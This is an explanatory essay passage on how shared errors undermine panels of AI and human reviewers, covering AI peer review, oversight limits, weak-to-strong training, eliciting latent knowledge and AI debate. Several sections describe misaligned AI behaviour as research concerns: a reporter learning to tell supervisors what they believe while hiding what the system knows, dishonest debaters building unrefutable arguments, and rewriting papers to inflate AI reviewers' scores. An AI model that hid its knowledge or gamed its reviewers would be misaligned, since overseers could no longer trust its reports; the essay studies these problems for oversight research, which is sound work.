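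The two explanations have different remedies. If the questions are hard, a developer can use a stronger model, allow more time or supply a calculator, and can often find these questions because the reviewers hesitate or disagree on them. If the reviewers learned the same falsehood, they may be confident and unanimous, and a stronger model trained on the same text may have learned it too, so the developer would need a reviewer with different information.

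The cause of shared mistakes doesn't affect how many errors get through. In the blind-spot example, 40 mistakes pass every reviewer whether they are very hard to spot or come from a bad web page. Zinner's result is a good reason not to infer a common cause from raw agreement, but not to trust a panel more. A developer should use the unadjusted overlap to predict how many errors will get through, and the adjusted figure to help decide what to do about them.

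### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 conference papers

Scientific peer review lets researchers compare panels of models with panels of human experts on the same work. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared these reviews with the recorded human reviews, and also had models take part in the authors' reply, the discussion among reviewers and the final decision.

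Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other humans' scores did, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 agreed most closely. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's, and the eight together missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

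Discussion didn't correct the shared errors. *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models' ratings moved closer to one another after they read each other's reviews, but not closer to the human ratings. The researchers also had nine models make the final decision on each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both made the reviewers independent and improved the panel's scores.

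"Error" here means disagreement with human judgement, which is itself unreliable. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees separately reviewed 882 papers. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Noise in the human scores would make all eight models look wrong together, but it should do the same to human reviewers, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between models and humans.

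Some of the models' shared "errors" may be valid points that the human reviewers overlooked, since concerns that only a model raised earned no credit in the main count of missed weaknesses. This is a serious possibility because AI reviews can now be very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found them better on every measure than reviews by well-paid experts. That result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding, because an editor could reasonably prefer one AI review to one human review and still gain much less from an eighth AI review than from a second human one.

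Shared weaknesses are also easier to exploit, because adding more reviewers offers little protection against a trick that works on all of them. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers for another machine learning conference, ICLR, and found that the AI reviewers agreed excessively, both on the same paper and across different papers. Having a language model rewrite a paper could also significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

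### Mistakes that people share with models

Models learn largely from human writing and can pick up experts' mistakes from it, so adding a human expert as a reviewer should help, but the expert may share some of the model's errors. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four chatbots about false medical beliefs concerning race, some of which earlier research had found among medical trainees. All four sometimes repeated such beliefs, and a doctor who held the same belief would have had no reason to correct it. Models released since 2023 may well do better on these misconceptions, which have been widely criticized.

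People and models can also fail on the same reasoning problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and 46 open models pairs of everyday problems that differed by a single word or in how they framed the question. Both groups tended to succeed on the same versions and fail on the same ones. The researchers considered whether some participants had secretly used a language model, which would have exaggerated the similarity.

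On other tasks, people and models make different enough mistakes to correct each other. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people were weakest at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues found that mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. This would be impossible if physicians and models always made the same mistakes.

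No study has yet measured how often experts and models make the same mistakes across many fields. A plausible guess is that the overlap is smallest for slips of attention and perception, which rarely show up in text, and largest for false beliefs that experts have written down. If so, a human reviewer would be least useful for errors like the one in the watch example. Between 2011 and 2019, a careful fact-checker who looked up the F-91W could have found the wrong year, 1991, in Wikipedia, confirmed it with the BBC and approved the assistant's answer.

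## Exposing an error that every supervisor shares

Suppose a developer has a human fact-checker and eight models check the assistant's answer about the watch, and all nine approve 1991. They would also have approved it if Casio had really launched the F-91W in 1991, so the developer can't learn from their approval whether the date is right.

### Two worlds with the same verdicts

If V stands for the whole set of verdicts, Bayes' theorem gives

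P(right | V) / P(wrong | V) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(V | right) / P(V | wrong)]

When the reviewers are certain to give the same verdicts in both worlds, the last factor is 1 and the developer's odds don't change. Processing the verdicts can't help her, because a majority vote, an average confidence or a count of disagreements depends only on V and so comes out the same in both worlds. If the reviewers also hold the same beliefs in both worlds, letting them discuss the answer won't help either, because they will have the same discussion.

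Real reviewers are usually at least a little more informative than this. If each approves 95% of right dates and 90% of wrong ones, one approval multiplies the odds that a date is right by 1.06. Nine approvals multiply the odds by 1.6 if the reviewers err independently, and by less if their errors overlap, as AI reviewers' errors usually do.

To find the mistake, the developer needs to observe something that differs between the two worlds, such as a Casio catalogue dated 1989. Each remedy below supplies additional information of this kind and fails where that information is unavailable.

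### What a supervisor can't see in the text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, proved two impossibility results about supervisors who see only what a model writes. One concerns a model that sees only the user's question. Their example is a question about what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one world the study exists and an honest model should report its conclusion. In the other there is no such study and an honest model should decline to answer. They call a model honest with margin ε if it does the right thing with probability at least 1 − ε. Since the model sees the same question in both worlds, its probabilities are the same too, and honesty in both would require

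P(correct answer) + P(declining) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

The right-hand side is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no such model exists.

This is true but limited, because a model that can look things up may see different documents in the two worlds. The other result covers that case. It assumes that the supervisor can put only limited effort into checking each answer, that checking a particular plausible answer would take more effort than this in both worlds, and that the reward depends only on what the supervisor sees. The model then gets the same reward for that answer whether it is true or invented. Mason and Anand conclude that no training on such rewards can teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other.

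That conclusion seems too strong. The proof shows that the rewards for this answer carry no information about the difference. But the model might learn to recognise inventions on questions the supervisor can check, and then apply that skill to this question. Whether models do this is an empirical question. Mason and Anand also limit their results to checking answers while a model is in use, and exclude annotators who can take as long as they like on each example.

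The argument also applies to chains of judges. If each judge sees only what the previous one passed on, no judge can recover information that an earlier one dropped. This limit does not apply to a later judge who goes back to the original material.

They propose giving the supervisor the model's token-by-token uncertainty as well as its text. For each token, this is the entropy of the probabilities the model gave to the possible next tokens. They tested this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the rest asked about such things as nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. Token entropy separated good responses from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.757, where 0.5 is chance. Answer length alone reached 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they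 were typically more confident when inventing things. Stated confidence did better in most of the experiments described earlier, perhaps because fewer of their questions were designed to provoke invention.

The practical gain was smaller than the theory might suggest. Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. If a supervisor could check 30% of them, picking at random would have raised this to about 83% at most. Picking by length raised it to 87.6%, and picking by entropy to 90.2%. The text therefore contained useful clues. The impossibility results rule out such clues by assuming that the supervisor sees exactly the same thing in both worlds.

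Entropy failed on citations because the models wrote invented references fluently, with low entropy, but were less certain when recalling the details of real ones. Mason and Anand take this as evidence that entropy measures how confidently a model writes rather than whether it is correct. They added a check of whether cited works exist, which raised the figure to 91.8%.

The extra channel can help when a model is guessing and its supervisor can't tell. In the watch case it would give false reassurance, because an assistant that has only ever read 1991 will write that year with low entropy.

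### A proof that contradicts what experts expected

A good proof can convince people who expected the opposite. The standard way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

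An internal OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that the exponent is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4. For a table with 10,000 rows, an exponent of 9/4 gives a value ten times larger than an exponent of 2, ignoring constant factors. A panel of experts who graded the answer "9/4" by what they expected might well have marked it wrong.

Mathematicians checked the October result by proving it again in other ways. Maier lists an independent proof by Rafael Pass and extensions by two other groups, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), by the computer scientist Amir Shpilka, explains the result and gives an explicit algorithm. For the November result, OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A reader has to confirm that the short statement at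 the top of the Lean file means what she thinks it means, but she doesn't have to trust the model or follow all 111 pages of the paper. The statement covers methods that add, subtract and multiply but don't divide. Strassen had already shown that, for most number systems, allowing division doesn't change the exponent.

How a proof is checked matters more than who wrote it. In October, OpenAI withdrew three of its model's manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error. None of them were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

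The additional information here is logical consequences that nobody had worked out. This resembles the three claims about the watch that turned out to conflict, but the chain of inference is much longer. The case is weak evidence that a model can doubt what everyone says, though, because researchers described 2 as a conjecture, so the question was open in the model's training text. It isn't clear whether the model or someone at OpenAI first suspected a higher value, and nobody needed to suspect it to find the proof. The proof supposes that some method beats 9/4 and derives a contradiction. A system that tries both to prove and to disprove statements could find such an argument without favouring one side.

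People also can't use a proof checker to find out what else a proof contains. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the November paper included a result on a different question, open since the 1970s, about how hard it is to determine whether a list contains duplicates. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

### Numbers that tested an insider's memory

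The other case from 2026 started with an accepted story rather than a conjecture. ECDSA, a widely used method of signing digital messages, uses elliptic curves that depend on published 160-bit numbers called seeds. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness.

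Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the best story available at the time, which was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had organised a reward for the answer, described the same belief in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). In an earlier article, Valsorda quoted someone who had heard the story from Solinas. Solinas had since tried every similar sentence he could think of, and none produced the seeds.

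In October 2026 an internal version of Claude found the real source in less than half an hour. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises how:

1. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of one.
2. In some seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was 0, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times. A common generator called lrand48 produces 31-bit numbers, which would leave that bit empty.
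3. The seeds for the best-known curves preserved less of the generator's output, so Claude used a standard algorithm to reconstruct the generator's internal state.
4. It ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which turned out to be the time on the computer's clock.

For the most widely used curve, P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 (UTC), and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself and got the same seeds.

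We can rule out coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If each second could start a run of 8,000 candidates, the method could produce about 5 × 10¹¹ seeds, out of 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit numbers. A seed with some other origin would have about one chance in 3 × 10³⁶ of matching one the method could produce.

Claude chose the new explanation while working on a question that people had picked. Anthropic writes that its staff took up the mystery to settle concerns about the standard, and Owen reports that some employees had already searched for the joke without success. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an employee then gave Claude the problem without mentioning the joke. Antipov (2026) writes in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* that Claude took a different approach, asking what traces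 late-1990s software might have left.

That doesn't show that Claude doubted the story. It may have known the story from its training text and set it aside, or it may never have considered it. Leaving the joke out of the prompt probably helped, since models often adopt whatever a prompt suggests. Solinas's own failed attempts were also already evidence against the story, and anyone who suspected the NSA had a motive to disbelieve it.

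Even so, this is an impressive example of correcting a mistaken belief without a new document. The bits had been public since 2000. The old story would have fit any bits, because the hash of an unknown sentence can look like anything, whereas Claude's explanation reproduces every bit of the seeds for P-256 and the other best-known curves. A supervisor who believed the old story could run the program and see that she was wrong.

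Claude couldn't recover the seed for B-163, a rarely used curve, and some of the choices behind the other seeds remain unexplained. The 876th candidate for P-256 would also have worked, and nobody knows why the NSA passed over it and several others like it. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency had chosen freely among the clock times and usable candidates, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, compared with 70 for a method two cryptographers had described for hiding a weakness.

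The F-91W's launch date allows no such calculation.

### Later events and planted answers

Reviewers can't have copied the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose nine reviewers endorse ten forecasts, and six come true. The developer wants to know whether the reviewers' endorsed forecasts are right 90% of the time, as they believe, or 60%. The six successes each favour the higher figure by 0.9 to 0.6, and the four failures favour the lower one by 0.4 to 0.1:

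(0.9 / 0.6)⁶ × (0.1 / 0.4)⁴ ≈ 0.044

The outcomes therefore favour the lower figure by about 22 to 1, so ten events can reveal overconfidence that no number of unanimous verdicts would have revealed.

This is also how physicists tested general relativity. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend twice as much as a calculation from Newton's theory gave. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse and measured a bend close to Einstein's figure. The two theories gave nearly the same predictions for almost everything else measurable at the time, so testing them required an observation for which their predictions clearly differed.

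Many claims imply few predictions that anyone will ever check. The false launch date implies that nobody will find a 1990 receipt for an F-91W, but a developer could wait decades for one to turn up. She also has to learn the outcome from somewhere other than the reviewers' usual sources. Next year's Wikipedia may still contain the error, in which case scoring their answers against it would not expose the mistake.

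A faster approach is for the developer to mix in items whose answers she already knows. Airports test their staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such errors, because reviewers who missed 5% would catch all 60 only 4.6% of the time.

She has to test the reviewers on false dates that the web supports. If she takes 60 correct launch years and changes them at random, reviewers who look the dates up will catch every change, because the web contradicts the new dates. Their perfect score won't show whether they can catch a false date that the web supports. To test that, she needs cases where the common sources were wrong and someone has since found the error. For example, she could show the reviewers only what the web contained about the F-91W in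 2015.

She could also take a random sample of answers that all nine reviewers approved and check them against the original catalogues. If 8 out of 100 are wrong, the rate of shared error is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 15%. The earlier calculation about unanimous sources used an assumed value for this rate. She can use the estimate to decide how far to trust the next unanimous approval, but not to identify which of the unchecked answers are wrong. She also needs access to the catalogues to do the check.

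### An answer more popular than people expect

Sometimes a few reviewers know the right answer but are outvoted. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find them without an answer key. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of others would say yes. Most said yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both sides were about equally confident.

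The rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who think it is predict many yes votes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also tend to predict many yes votes, because they expect others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the rule selects it.

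Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Everyone knows these two rates but isn't sure which applies. Someone who gives a probability of p to Philadelphia should therefore predict a yes vote of

p × 90% + (1 − p) × 60%

If everyone starts out thinking Philadelphia is twice as likely as not, those who vote yes end up 75% sure of it and predict that 82.5% of people will vote yes. Those who vote no still give it a one-in-three chance and predict 70%. With 60 yes votes and 40 no votes, the average prediction is 77.5%. The actual figure is only 60%, so the surprisingly popular rule selects "no". This result is guaranteed because every prediction is a weighted average of 60% and 90%, and is therefore higher than the actual 60%.

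Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. Unlike majority voting, it uses what people know about one another's beliefs, which their votes alone don't reveal.

The rule depends on people voting differently in the two worlds, and it needs at least a small informed minority. It can never overturn a unanimous verdict, because an answer with 100% of the vote can't be less popular than people predicted. It may even strengthen the verdict. If nine reviewers all approve 1991, and each predicts that one or two of the others will object, then 1991 gets more votes than predicted, which makes it surprisingly popular.

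A minority that knows about 1989 is also a source of dissent. If an assistant has read one such source among a hundred, the rule can help it give that source the right weight, but the rule doesn't help an assistant whose ten documents all agree.

### Students that learn more than their teacher knows

Supervisors' mistakes can spread through training as well as through approval. If people mark false answers as correct and a developer trains a model on their marks, the model might simply learn the mistakes. It sometimes does better. Collin Burns and colleagues (2023), then mostly at OpenAI, tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model as the flawed supervisor of a much stronger one. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the strong model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to see what it was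 capable of, and measured

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. A student with 75% accuracy, a teacher with 60% and a ceiling of 80% would give 0.75.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. When judging which chatbot reply people would prefer, it recovered only around a tenth. These models are now old, but the explanation still applies. The additional information was what GPT-4 had already learned from its original training text. This covered most of what it needed, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

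Burns and colleagues got closer to 80% on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the teacher's label + α × mismatch with the student's own best guess

The added term encourages the student to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher. This helps if the student is usually right when they disagree. If the student has learned the same false date as the teacher, the two agree, and the term only makes the student more confident in that date.

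Students also copied their weak supervisors' mistakes. With longer training, accuracy on the true answers could fall while agreement with the weak labels kept rising. Burns and colleagues warned that their set-up might be too easy, because a strong model may have more trouble imitating a small model's errors, which are rare in its training text, than human errors, which are common there.

Whether a student model learns its teacher's errors probably depends mainly on how those errors are distributed. Suppose a teacher marks 1,000 launch years as true or false and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't predict them, and it does best by giving the mark that is usually right for each kind of case. It could then be right every time, although its teacher was right only 80% of the time. But if the teacher wrongly approves every false date that appears on Wikipedia, the student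 can learn to approve whatever Wikipedia says. Krestnikov's small maths models likewise resisted random errors but learned coherent ones.

Later work supports this. Moses Charikar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the errors are average squared errors and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student improves on its teacher to the extent that it fails to reproduce the teacher's labels, and a perfect imitator gains nothing. The conditions include that the student is capable of representing the truth, so misfit alone is no proof of improvement. Goel and colleagues also found larger gains when the teacher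 and the student knew different things.

This is the gap in Mason and Anand's argument about rewards. A supervisor who can't distinguish two cases can still train a model that can, because the model has knowledge of its own. But someone has to check whether the model can do this, and the supervisor's labels will count the model's improvements as errors.

### Reporting what the supervisor would believe

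An AI system that knows more than its supervisor might also learn to hide what it knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) described this worry in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, while everyone watching believes it is still there.

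The developer wants to train a part of the system, which the paper calls a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. She trains it on cases where she is sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would get all of these right:

- One translates what the system knows into an answer.
- One works out what a person watching the camera would conclude, and gives that answer.

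The two reporters differ only when the person would be wrong, and she can't label those cases correctly. If she mislabels some of them, the reporter that imitates her scores higher. This is the two-worlds argument applied to training, and the result is worse than simple ignorance. An assistant that had found a 1989 catalogue would lose marks for reporting it to graders who believed the date was 1991, and could learn to keep giving their date.

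The paper considers several ways to favour the translator, but each has a counterexample. Preferring the simpler reporter, for example, could fail if the system represents the world so differently from us that imitating a person is simpler than translating. The best practical test uses people who know less than the developer. She could train the reporter on the judgements of staff who haven't heard about the trick with the picture, and then ask about cases where she knows the trick fooled them. A reporter that passes by not repeating the staff's mistakes can go beyond what they know, but it may still imitate someone as well informed as the developer.

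### Two models arguing before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed making the supervisor better informed instead. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which one wins. Each model is rewarded for winning, which gives it an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, which would let the judge settle questions she couldn't answer alone.

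Debate has worked well when the debaters had read something that the judge hadn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a short story, using quotations from it as evidence. Judges who couldn't read the story were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

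Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate worked better than letting a weak model answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The results were mixed on tasks such as maths, where everyone had the same information. The information that the successful debates added came mostly from the hidden text.

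Longer arguments create another difficulty. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the opponent knew it was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. The judge then has no way to distinguish that argument from a sound one of the same length.

Debaters who want to win also have a reason to appeal to what the judge already believes. If the judge has read the same ten documents, the model arguing for 1991 has an easy job, and its opponent can't cite any source for 1989. The opponent's best move is to challenge the documents' agreement as evidence. If it can point to signs of copying, the judge might count the ten documents as one confirmation instead of ten, and send someone to look for a catalogue. Without such signs, the opponent can argue only that the documents might share an error, and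 that argument could be made against every correct date too.
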